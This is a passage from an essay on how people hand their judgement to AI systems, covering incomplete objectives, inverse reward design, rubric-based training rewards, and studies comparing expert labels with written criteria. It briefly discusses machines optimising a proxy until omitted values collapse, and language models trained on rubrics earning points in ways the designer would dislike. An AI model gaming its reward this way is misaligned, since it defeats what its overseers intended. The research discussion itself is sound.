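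Taken literally, this conclusion is too strong for ordinary requests. People can safely ask firefighters to get someone out of a building, even if they disagree with them about things such as religion and animals. The firefighters only need to share the values that a rescue is likely to affect. Yudkowsky could reply that firefighters have few ways of getting anyone out, so ordinary decency is enough to judge nearly all of them. He does exempt listeners that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A program that can only accept or reject stories might ruin an issue of the magazine, but it can't blow up the office. So I think we can conclude only that a listener with more ways of meeting a request needs to share more of the speaker's values.

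Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 to correct readers who thought the essay predicted that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. His claim is about how much a system would have to *value* for a wish to be safe. A system could explain why nobody should blow up the building and still do it if its goal is distance from the building.

### Objectives that leave something out

Like the Outcome Pump's user, engineers leave things out when they turn a request into mathematics. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) survey ways to translate such requests in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*. For example, an official might ask that projects serving larger populations be more likely to get funding. An engineer could add or remove training examples, penalise the model during training for breaking this pattern, or only consider models that follow it. This request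 is easy to translate. Requests about social norms or ethics may be difficult to state precisely, as Chen and colleagues point out, so an engineer with a deadline may well leave them out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to study what happens when a person gives a machine an incomplete goal. The person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

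Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly to raise an attribute in the proxy and get a better score, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a program divides 100 hours of revision between two attributes of a story, spending a hours on the plot and b hours on the prose. The value of the result is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either attribute adds less than the one before. The editor's objective includes only the plot.

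| Hours on plot (a) | Hours on prose (b) | Value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

An even split gives 14.1 and maximising a alone gives 10, so if the program started from an even split, the editor would have done better not to run it. If it started from 10 hours on the plot, its first changes would help, and she might reasonably conclude that her objective was a good one. Most of the loss comes late, since moving the first 40 hours from prose to plot after the even split lowers the total by about 1.5 points, and moving the last 10 lowers it by more than 2.6.

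Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar pattern in a made-up recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimises the proxy, overall value rises, levels off and then falls.

The second theorem says when the loss has no limit. For any level of value, however low, the machine eventually pushes the world below it, provided that two conditions hold:

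- Moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. In mathematical terms, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

In the revision example, the program can't spend less than zero hours on the prose, so the value never drops below 10 and the second condition isn't met. The first condition matters too, because if the value were a + b, every split would be worth 100 and leaving out the prose wouldn't lower it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every incomplete objective is ruinous. It also assumes that the machine optimises without stopping. A program that stopped at 60 hours on the plot would lose less than a tenth of a point compared with the even split.

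Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything the objective doesn't mention, though this is hard when nobody has a list of what has been left out. The other is for the person to keep revising the objective. At each stage she names the attributes that matter most at the margin, lets the machine improve them briefly, and then looks again. They prove that these revisions help if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for her to react.

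The second remedy suits someone with tacit judgement. The editor could never have written down √a + √b, but she can read a draft and say that the plot is fine now and the sentences need work. However, she has to keep reading drafts, which the publisher hoped to avoid.

### How contracts cope with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker gets for every action in every situation, but economists accept that people can hardly ever write one. The parties can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they do think of takes time and money. Some of what they care about is also impossible to prove to a court. Even a simple contract like "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the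 crop or the peas are rotten. Designers of objectives face much the same obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified objectives as routine and largely unavoidable.

Contracts still work because their wording is only part of the agreement. Suppose a robot gets a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase appears on its usual path. The reward has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid per box walks around the vase, though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows her employer might charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, and she would feel bad about breaking it anyway. Courts and customs supply terms that the parties left out, and since both sides know this, they can sign a short contract without much worry.

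A designer can't simply add these customs to the objective. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the worker should perhaps let the vase break, unless it is sacred to the patients and they believe breaking it would slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a machine would need to be able to work out what a community would condemn in a given case, and would need a built-in penalty for doing what the community would condemn. They don't claim to know how to build this ability, which is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

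The economics of contracts also suggests that designers should sometimes leave something measurable out of an objective. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so economists have argued that a fixed salary can be better. If the publisher pays the assistant for each story he gets through, he will likewise read faster and less carefully. In the revision example, the editor might do better to give no objective than to give one about the plot.

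### Reading an objective as evidence

A sensible assistant takes an editor's instruction as a clue to what she wants, and considers what she had in mind when she gave it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues try to make a machine do the same. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her objective on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never thought about, and may drive into it if it takes her objective literally.

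Their method treats the stated objective as an observation. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write an objective if that objective leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she was thinking of:

P(stated objective | intended objective, test environment) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the value, under the intended objective, of the behaviour that the stated objective would produce in the test environment. β represents how good the designer is at writing objectives. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which objectives the designer may have intended from the one stated.

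Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to Alice not minding lava and to her minding it very much. Her maps contained no lava, so both possibilities predict the same behaviour on them. Her stated objective is therefore equally likely under each, and the probabilities stay at 50 per cent. The robot remains uncertain whether lava is bad, but it can tell that her objective is no guide to lava. It then plans cautiously by choosing the route whose worst outcome across the possible objectives is least bad, which takes it around the lava.

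Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were about 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method drove into lava less often than robots that took the objective literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into one of the known types. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the robots that took the objective literally. Sorting the ground first also made it harder for the robots that used the method to infer what Alice might have intended.

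The paper acknowledges that such a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of an unexpected pot of gold. It suggests having the robot ask the designer instead. This would have helped with the editor's spring issue of very short stories, because a program that knew her old criteria came from longer stories could have passed the short ones to her rather than rejecting them all.

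The method also works only if the robot's list of possible objectives includes something close to the true one. In these experiments, every candidate was a weighted sum of features that the robot could measure. If the editor's verdict depends on something that the program's features don't capture, the program can't infer it from her instructions. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), makes the designer's task easier. She writes a separate objective for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one that should fit them all. The editor might likewise find it easier to say what she wants from ghost stories and war stories separately than from stories in general.

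### Rubrics as training rewards

In 2025 and 2026, written criteria, or rubrics, became a common source of rewards for training language models. Developers had already used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that has to pass tests. Rubrics extend this to tasks without such a check, such as giving medical advice or writing long reports.

A rubric used in training is a list of criteria with points attached, often written for one request. A person may write it, or a language model may draft it from an expert's sample answer. The model in training produces several answers to the request. Another language model, the judge, checks which criteria each answer meets, and the points for those criteria add up to the answer's reward. Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

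Suppose the editor gives a story 5 points if the ending follows from what the characters have done, 3 if there are no stock phrases and 2 if it is under 4,000 words, and takes off 4 if the narrator explains the moral. A story under 4,000 words with a good ending, a few stock phrases and no explained moral scores 7. One that meets all three positive criteria but explains its moral scores 6. Training therefore favours the first story, and the editor can see why and change the weights if she disagrees.

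Ryle's difficulty about applying rules comes up again here, since something has to determine whether an ending "follows". The judge model does this using whatever sense of endings it acquired in pretraining. Its role is a little like that of the courts in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, because it fills gaps in the rubric. But its interpretation may differ from the editor's, and she will see few of its decisions. Some developers instead write one general document of principles, often called a constitution, which relies even more on the model's interpretation.

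The omitted-attributes result applies to rubrics too. This one gives no points for humour, so training will tend to remove jokes that add words or risk a stock phrase. The editor can add a line about humour once she notices, much as the man with the Outcome Pump can rule out explosions. Writing a new rubric for each request makes such gaps less likely, because she can think about one story at a time, but it doesn't eliminate them. With enough training, a model may still find answers that earn the points in ways she would dislike. Reward models trained on human choices have a similar weakness.

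### Why write criteria down at all

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues in Communications of the ACM that researchers have gone too far in letting machines learn from examples instead of stating what they want. He accepts that learning from examples was right for recognising faces or voices, where nobody can state the rules, but says researchers then began to use it where people do know the rules. One team trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, though the rules of the puzzle are simple. He has also heard of companies that turn their standard operating procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures from the data. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

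Kambhampati concedes that such an employee might notice things about the company that aren't in the manual. But this would take a long time, and he might learn the wrong thing. Kambhampati cites a commercial melanoma detector that was easily misled by surgeons' ink marks next to harmless moles. A dermatologist could have told its builders in one sentence that ink doesn't matter. Similarly, a program might need hundreds of rejections to find the magazine's rule against Christmas stories, and could still mistake it for a rule against stories with snow in them.

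His complaint that AI systems don't accept explicit advice is dated, because anyone can now give a language model instructions in plain words, which makes the waste he describes easier to avoid. But the complaint still partly applies to rubric rewards. The judge is given the criteria, but the model being trained may receive only the scores and have to infer the criteria from them.

Kambhampati's other argument is about accountability. People affected by a decision should be able to understand and contest it, which they can't do if the system works from representations that nobody shares. This seems to me the better argument, because it applies even where examples would produce more accurate verdicts. If the magazine publishes a rule against stories over 4,000 words, a writer can point out that hers is 3,900, or argue that the rule is unfair to novellas. If she gets only a score of 0.31, she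 has no stated reason to dispute. Written criteria also help two editors who disagree about a story find out which criterion divides them, and someone at the magazine might object to the rule about the donor if it were written down.

This benefit depends on the criteria producing the decisions. An editor who rejects a story because it bores her can later cite the rule about stock phrases, and the writer will then argue about the wrong thing. Similarly, a model trained on rubric scores could have learned some other pattern that happens to earn the points. To contest its decision properly, the writer would need to know whether the story fails the published criteria, and someone at the magazine would have to read the story to find out.

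## What a label carries and what it leaves out

The editor can also hand over her verdicts without explaining them. Someone decides how much of each case to show her and what to ask. She answers, someone may combine her answers with other people's, and a training procedure fits a model to the result. Each of these steps can lose some of her judgement, even with ten thousand labels, though the loss doesn't always matter.

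### Chick sexing

Chick sexing is the standard example of a skill that people learn from verdicts alone. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, before they spend money feeding birds that will never lay. A professional squeezes open the chick's vent, looks at it for about half a second and drops the bird into one of two trays. Good sexers get through about a thousand chicks an hour and are right more than 98 per cent of the time. Yet according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

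Learners sort live birds while an expert checks the results. The five professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* estimated that they took two or three months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and two to six years to reach their best. None remembered seeing a simple diagram during training.

Biederman and Shiffrar also watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 pictures. He circled the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. The psychologists then compared the beads and noticed that the male ones were convex and the female ones flat or concave. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

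They tested this cue on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and described male beads as usually round, like a ball or watermelon, and female ones as pointed or flat. Both groups then sorted the pictures again in a different order.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
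|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

The two groups of novices came from different universities, so they may have differed in other ways, though they started with similar scores. The comparison with the professionals is less fair, because the pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types. A sexer who is unsure about a live chick can also vary the pressure on the bead and watch how its shape changes. The novices hadn't learned to handle a bird, and Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that the novices could have matched professionals in a hatchery.

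After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This is better evidence than the novices' 84 per cent accuracy that the two groups were judging on the same grounds, because people who judge on different grounds can easily both be right but are less likely to make the same mistakes.

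So even when a sexer sincerely says he doesn't know how he decides, someone might still be able to describe what he is responding to. Some sexers had partly described it themselves, calling males "round" and females "pointy". But the bead's shape may not be the whole skill. Sexers also spoke of matching birds to "types". One counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers need to remember particular types for the rare birds whose beads don't show the usual contrast.

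Learners can acquire all this from verdicts partly because the verdicts are very reliable. When two sexers disagreed about a chick, they could cut it open to check its sex.

### A model of the judge

A program can learn from verdicts without anyone finding the cue. In Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. They had each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and they rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best predicted that psychologist's ratings:

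predicted rating = w₁ × score 1 + w₂ × score 2 + … + w₁₁ × score 11 (plus a constant)

Goldberg set the weights without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then compared both the psychologists and their models with those diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. The improvement was small but consistent, with 86 per cent of the models more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

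It seems odd that a copy could be better than the original. Goldberg's explanation is that psychologists get tired, bored and distracted, so they may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. He uses an equation that separates this effect from the knowledge that a formula leaves out:

- model's accuracy = G × Rₑ
- judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

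Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. C measures how far the judge is right in ways that no weighted sum captures. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the judge, the first term is 77 per cent of that, or 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05. (The total is slightly above 0.28 because these are rounded averages.) So the psychologists knew something that their models missed, but they lost more accuracy by departing from their own weights.

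Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, casts doubt on part of this explanation. If the models worked by extracting each judge's sound policy from his inconsistent behaviour, the judge's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Corrigan chose weights at random, except that each score had to count in the right direction. On the same patients, these random models averaged 0.30, almost as good as the models of the psychologists. Giving every score equal weight did better than either, at 0.34. Consistency still helps, but the psychologists' main contribution to the formula was knowing which scores to use and in which direction each should count.

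The models' outputs certainly weren't based on the psychologists' reasons. According to Goldberg, people who used the questionnaire believed that the important differences lay in patterns of scores, in which the meaning of one score depends on the others. A weighted sum can't represent such a pattern. Dawes also describes an experiment in which people had to learn made-up values for a set of ellipses. Each value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were the ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness. Adding the three features gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, against 0.84 for the people. But addition is the wrong rule, because an ellipse with features 2, 2 and 2 is worth 12 and one with 1, 1 and 4 is worth 9, although both add up to 6.

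This is more useful to someone who wants accurate diagnoses than to a publisher who wants the editor's judgement. Goldberg could tell that his models improved on the psychologists because he had the diagnoses. When a screening program's verdict differs from the editor's, the program may have corrected a lapse or failed to capture something she saw, and the publisher has no independent answer to check against. The publisher could measure how often she lapses by giving her some stories twice. Since she seldom changes her mind on a second reading, a program whose verdicts often differ from hers is probably failing to capture something she sees.

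### What the judge gets to see

The psychologists and their models worked from the same 11 numbers. Dawes writes that he could find no study in which clinical judgement beat statistical prediction, but he limits this claim to cases where both use the same information in codable form. In ordinary practice, experts usually have more information than that and can look for more.

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers, most of them also radiologists, at a large American hospital for 11 months as they considered five image-reading tools. The tools' developers reported impressive results. One tool, which estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, had an AUC of 0.989 for telling normal from abnormal growth. AUC measures how well a tool separates two groups of cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But all five tools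 disappointed the managers in trials at the hospital. One manager said the tool for outlining brain tumours "takes half the scalp with it" when it draws the outline.

Developers call the labels they train and test on "ground truth". *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* explains that the term comes from remote sensing, where one definition is information measured at ground level rather than interpreted from remotely collected data. For the bone-age tool, the ground truth was the average of three radiologists' readings of the X-ray, so it was itself an interpretation of the picture. There is no outside test of bone age to check it against.

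The managers came to think that these labels recorded what radiologists conclude and left out how they work. Lebovitz and colleagues call the first "know-what" and the second "know-how", drawing on Ryle and Polanyi. A radiologist looks at the patient's earlier images, considers the clinical history, asks a colleague about a puzzling case, and orders another scan if she is still unsure. The breast ultrasound tool received two cropped images. A manager who looked into the mammogram tool discovered that the researchers had withheld earlier images from the people reading the mammograms, to keep the comparison with the machine fair. In the clinic, radiologists would regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice.

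The source of the labels in the mammogram case is a little unclear. Lebovitz and colleagues say these radiologists produced them, but also report that the tool's ground truth consisted of biopsy results. If the tool learned from biopsy results, the missing images may have made the radiologists look worse in the comparison without affecting what it learned.

A field study like this also can't show how much of the disappointment came from the labels. The developers of the brain tumour tool had used cleaner images than the hospital's own, and a manager wondered whether the bone-age tool followed a different standard from the one he and his colleagues had learned. The hospital also tested some of the tools against the opinions of just one or two of its radiologists, and one manager admitted she had no idea how good those opinions were.

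The hospital went on exploring three of the tools anyway. One sorted chest X-rays so that urgent cases came first. It could be useful without the radiologists' know-how because a radiologist would still read every X-ray in the usual way. The managers kept the tumour tool partly because they thought their existing way of measuring tumours was terrible. The future of the two breast tools, which assessed whether a growth was likely to be cancer, was less certain.

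### What the question asks

Two people can look at the same complete case and label it differently because they are answering different questions. Suppose the magazine has a rule against clichés, and the publisher pays assistants to label 200 stories. He could ask them whether a story contains a stock phrase, or whether it breaks the rule. The answers can differ because a character may use a stock phrase as a joke, and a reader deciding whether to fault the writer will usually let that pass. The first question seems more objective, and its answers might be useful for other purposes. But if 60 stories contain a stock phrase and readers would fault only 35 of them, a program that learned perfectly from the first set of labels would reject 25 stories that readers wouldn't fault.

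Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues found this kind of difference in experiments reported in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023). People labelled the same objects differently depending on whether they were asked a factual question (whether a feature was present) or a normative one (whether the object broke a rule). Models trained on the factual labels made significantly different judgements from models trained on the normative labels, and tended to be harsher. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the choice of question could affect a model's performance more than factors researchers usually worry about, such as dataset size.

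A model trained on factual labels may be stricter than any of the people who supplied them. The labellers recorded only whether a feature was present. Someone else decided that its presence would count as a violation, so the labellers had no chance to make an exception. This problem is different from the common worry that labels pass on the labellers' biases.

The obvious remedy is to ask people the question the program will have to answer. This makes the labels harder to reuse, since a magazine that relaxes its rule about clichés would have to collect new labels. It may also produce more disagreement, because people who agree that a phrase appears in a text can still disagree about whether it matters.

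### What fits into the answer

A label is often a single word, which doesn't record how sure the labeller was. Some chick sexers admitted that they hid possible mistakes by putting ambiguous birds in with the males. They had good reason to care about mistakes, since one hatchery paid them a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error. A program trained on the contents of the trays would learn that doubtful chicks are male, and it couldn't distinguish the birds a sexer was confident were male from those he had put there to be safe.

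The editor's file has a similar problem. She may be 99 per cent sure of one story and 55 per cent sure of another that she accepted because the issue was four pages short. If both are labelled "accept", training pushes the program's prediction towards 100 per cent for each. She could record her confidence instead, much as Goldberg's psychologists did with an 11-step scale. That keeps more of her judgement, provided she uses the scale in roughly the same way throughout the year. Pinhanez is pessimistic about this, citing evidence that labellers get bored, make frequent mistakes and apply concepts whose meaning drifts over time. He also mentions studies in which people training a machine tried to encourage it and avoided being too harsh, so their labels reflected this leniency as well as their judgement of the case.

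A label also leaves out the reasons for a judgement, although they can be recorded. Chen and colleagues describe methods that store extra information with each label, such as which features of the case mattered. The editor could underline the sentence at which she lost interest. If she underlines sentences at varied points in stories of every length, a program has less basis for inferring that she dislikes short ones. Polanyi would warn that she may underline the wrong sentence, since she wasn't attending to individual sentences when she lost interest.

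An expert's observations can be more informative than the overall judgement they form from them. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the recorded features did predict survival. If the doctors had supplied only their ratings, as labellers usually do, nobody could have recovered this information from the ratings.

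An expert may also not want to give a verdict yet. A radiologist can ask for another scan, but a labelling form may offer only "malignant" and "benign". The editor sometimes tells an author that she will take the story if he cuts the last page. If the magazine's files pair her final "accept" with his first draft, the program learns that she liked an ending she had asked him to remove. A "can't tell" button would help with doubtful cases. Recording what the expert would need to know, or what the author would have to change, takes more work but also gives the program some information about how the expert decides.

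### When labellers disagree

Projects that can afford it collect several verdicts on each case and merge them, often by majority vote. If each of five readers makes independent careless mistakes on 10 per cent of stories, a majority of them will be wrong on fewer than 1 per cent. In Goldberg's data, the average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model.

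Pooling judgements doesn't correct mistakes that everyone makes. In one of the chick pictures, the angle made a female's concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called the bird a male. A vote would have produced a wrong label that looked very trustworthy because it was unanimous.

Majority voting also discards the votes of a minority with a different standard, just as it discards careless mistakes. Suppose five readers label 1,000 stories for the magazine, and 100 of the stories spell out a regional accent phonetically. Three readers don't mind this. The other two grew up in the region, find it mocking, and reject all 100. If the stories are otherwise good, each passes by three votes to two. The merged file contains 100 acceptances and no record of the objections, though 40 per cent of the votes on those stories were rejections. A program trained on this file will learn that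 phonetic spelling is fine. Labelling more stories won't help, because the same two readers will be outvoted each time.

Weighting the readers' votes by their estimated reliability can make this worse. Some methods assume that each case has one true label and estimate how often each labeller is wrong by comparing their labels with everyone else's. Such a method would rate the two readers as unreliable and give their votes less weight on other stories too.

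Averaging numbers can cause a similar problem. For its trial of the bone-age tool, the hospital averaged two radiologists' assessments. Radiologists use different atlases to judge bone age, and Lebovitz and colleagues report that no single one is standard. If one radiologist used one atlas and judged the bone age to be nine years, and the other used a different atlas and judged it to be ten, the average of nine and a half might be wrong by both atlases.

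Builders can preserve the disagreement in several ways. The simplest is to train on the proportions, known as soft labels, so that the accent stories are labelled 60 per cent instead of "accept". A program trained this way can at least flag such stories as contentious. But five undecided readers choosing almost at random could also produce 60 per cent, so soft labels record how much people disagreed but not that the same two people objected each time.

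A builder can keep that information by training a model to predict each reader's verdict separately. Most of the model is shared and learns about stories in general from all 5,000 verdicts, while a small part is specific to each reader. The model can then learn the pattern in the two readers' objection and apply it to new stories. The builder needs to know who gave each label, and needs enough labels from each person to distinguish their standard from a few verdicts given on bad days. When thousands of people each label only a handful of cases, builders may have to group them by background or by their past answers, which risks giving someone the opinions of a group they don't agree with.

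Someone still has to decide what to do with a story that three predicted readers accept and two reject. One approach lets the program's user choose the panel. The publisher might ask for more readers from the region when a story is set there, and the program would predict how that panel would vote. He would then be choosing the mix of readers openly, whereas in an ordinary majority vote the mix depends on who happened to be hired.

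Pinhanez would send the question back to the experts. He imagines nutritionists building an assistant for people with diabetes. When two of them teach it things that seem to conflict, it reports the conflict to the group, who discuss it in a forum and try to reach a conclusion. If the five readers did this, the three might see why the spelling was insulting, or the two might decide that some writers use it affectionately. Even if they went on disagreeing, the editor would learn about the disagreement.

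## Experiments that compare labels with written criteria

An expert's written criteria and her past decisions each leave out part of her judgement. Several research teams have tried both on the same task. Past decisions usually gave better results than written criteria, but the experiments differ in who wrote the criteria. In two of them, the researchers also used the past decisions to produce a second set of written criteria.

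### Two sets of soybean rules

*Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) was an early comparison of two ways to give an expert system its rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. The researchers wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made a diagnosis. A learning program produced the other set by searching for rules that fitted pathologists' diagnoses of 290 plants. Both sets used information that a grower could report without a microscope, such as leaf spots and recent rainfall.

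The pathologists could say which factors mattered most. In their rule for powdery mildew, 80 per cent of the score came from the time of year, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper leaf surface. The other 20 per cent came from dry weather and normal or above-normal temperatures. A plant with all three main factors and one of the weather conditions scored 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program suggested the disease with the highest score, along with any others that had similar scores.

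The results for 340 test cases appear in a 1983 report by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*.

| | Pathologists' rules | Rules learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease, but often didn't rank it first. This suggests the pathologists were better at naming useful signs than at saying how much each should count.

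The comparison may have favoured the learned rules. The program learned from pathologists' diagnoses, and the test also counted a pathologist's diagnosis as the right answer. Errors in the records could also have helped it. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, applied the pathologists' rules by hand to a copy of the cases from a public archive and couldn't reproduce the published results. Her notes in Bloedorn and Edwards (1992), *Soybean data explanation*, list 144 plants recorded as having a "normal" stem but also as having fallen over. She suspected that someone had swapped the codes for yes and no.

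She also found that the two sets of rules contradicted each other about one leaf disease. The pathologists' rule required normal or heavy rain, and the learned rule required normal or light rain. The archived cases fitted the learned rule, but a second file from Michalski fitted the pathologists' rule. If the rainfall records were wrong, the learning program would have learned the error and scored well because of it. The archive's copy wasn't identical to the original data, though, and removing the contradictions hardly changed Edwards's results.

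Anyone can read the learned rules. One diagnoses purple seed stain when the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size. So the examples contained information that the pathologists hadn't given but that could still be put into words.

### The best criteria anyone can find

To test whether examples convey something that written criteria leave out, researchers need to compare a model trained on people's choices with the best available criteria from any source. Spangher and colleagues attempted this in October 2026 on 42 tasks from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made for their own purposes, such as accepting a paper or voting for a joke.

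For each task they built three predictors from the same small language model, and gave each one more to work with:

- The program model uses only checks that code can carry out, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests.
- The criteria model adds a judge model's scores on written criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads a story aloud.
- The full model reads the text itself as well as the scores, and learns directly from people's choices.

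The articulability gap is how much better the full model predicts the choices than the criteria model does:

articulability gap = full model's AUC − criteria model's AUC

AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a text people chose above one they didn't. Spangher and colleagues also measure a verifiability gap, which is the criteria model's AUC minus the program model's.

The articulability gap means little if the criteria are poor. Spangher and colleagues therefore had language models study chosen and unchosen texts and propose criteria that might separate them. They also drew on a bank of 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They reworded each criterion until its scores stopped improving.

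They then estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add, using a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If nearly everything in the latest round of searching has turned up before, there is probably little left to find:

value still to be found ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is how much the last round of new criteria improved the score, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that had not appeared before. If the last round added 0.006 and a quarter of its proposals were new, undiscovered criteria could add at most 0.006 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.002. The estimate assumes the search finds the most valuable criteria roughly first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting their searches short at 30 points and checking what the later rounds added, and it held every time. The estimate could still be wrong if there were even one valuable criterion that no search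 proposed.

### How much of an upvote can be put into words

One task uses a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. The criteria model predicted the popular stories with an AUC of 0.607 using 8 criteria and 0.665 using 144, with a projected limit of 0.668. The full model's AUC was 0.792, about 0.127 higher than the criteria model's with 144 criteria.

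Spangher and colleagues also express this as an articulated share, the part of the full model's success that the criteria model achieves. Both scores are measured from 0.5, since guessing earns that much:

articulated share = (criteria model's AUC − 0.5) / (full model's AUC − 0.5)

This gives 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 per cent, which is the figure they report for crowd-rated stories. But the full model may predict votes from things that have nothing to do with a story's quality. Horror prompts, for example, might attract both more first-person stories and more votes, so a model could learn to favour the first person. As Spangher and colleagues removed up to 70 such spurious cues, the full model's score fell towards 0.73. When they gave the criteria model spurious cues as well, its score rose to about 0.69. The share depends a good deal on which of these scores go into the formula:

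| | Criteria model | Full model | Gap | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full model uses spurious cues | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.127 | 57% |
| Both use them | 0.69 | 0.792 | 0.102 | 65% |
| Neither uses them | 0.665 | 0.73 | 0.065 | 72% |

The last two rows seem fairer because they treat both models alike. But 0.73 may be too low, since readers might really prefer first-person stories, and removing that cue would remove part of their taste. All three shares also leave out whatever the full model failed to learn, and with an accuracy of 0.792, it still puts the less popular story first about one time in five.

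Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gaps. More elaborate ways of combining the criteria didn't help. They estimated that an ideal judge model would add at most 0.031 to the criteria model's score on any task. That is small compared with a gap of 0.127, but nearly half of a gap of 0.065.

### Which judgements leave the largest gap

Written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61 to 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures seem to be averages, because the criteria missed as much as 26 per cent on some mathematics tasks and 28 per cent on some coding tasks. Even in mathematics, people judge more than correctness. On a question-and-answer site, programs that checked formulas and proofs barely predicted which answers people accepted, with an AUC of 0.55 or less. Criteria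 such as whether the argument was brief, clear and free of logical jumps reached about 0.65.

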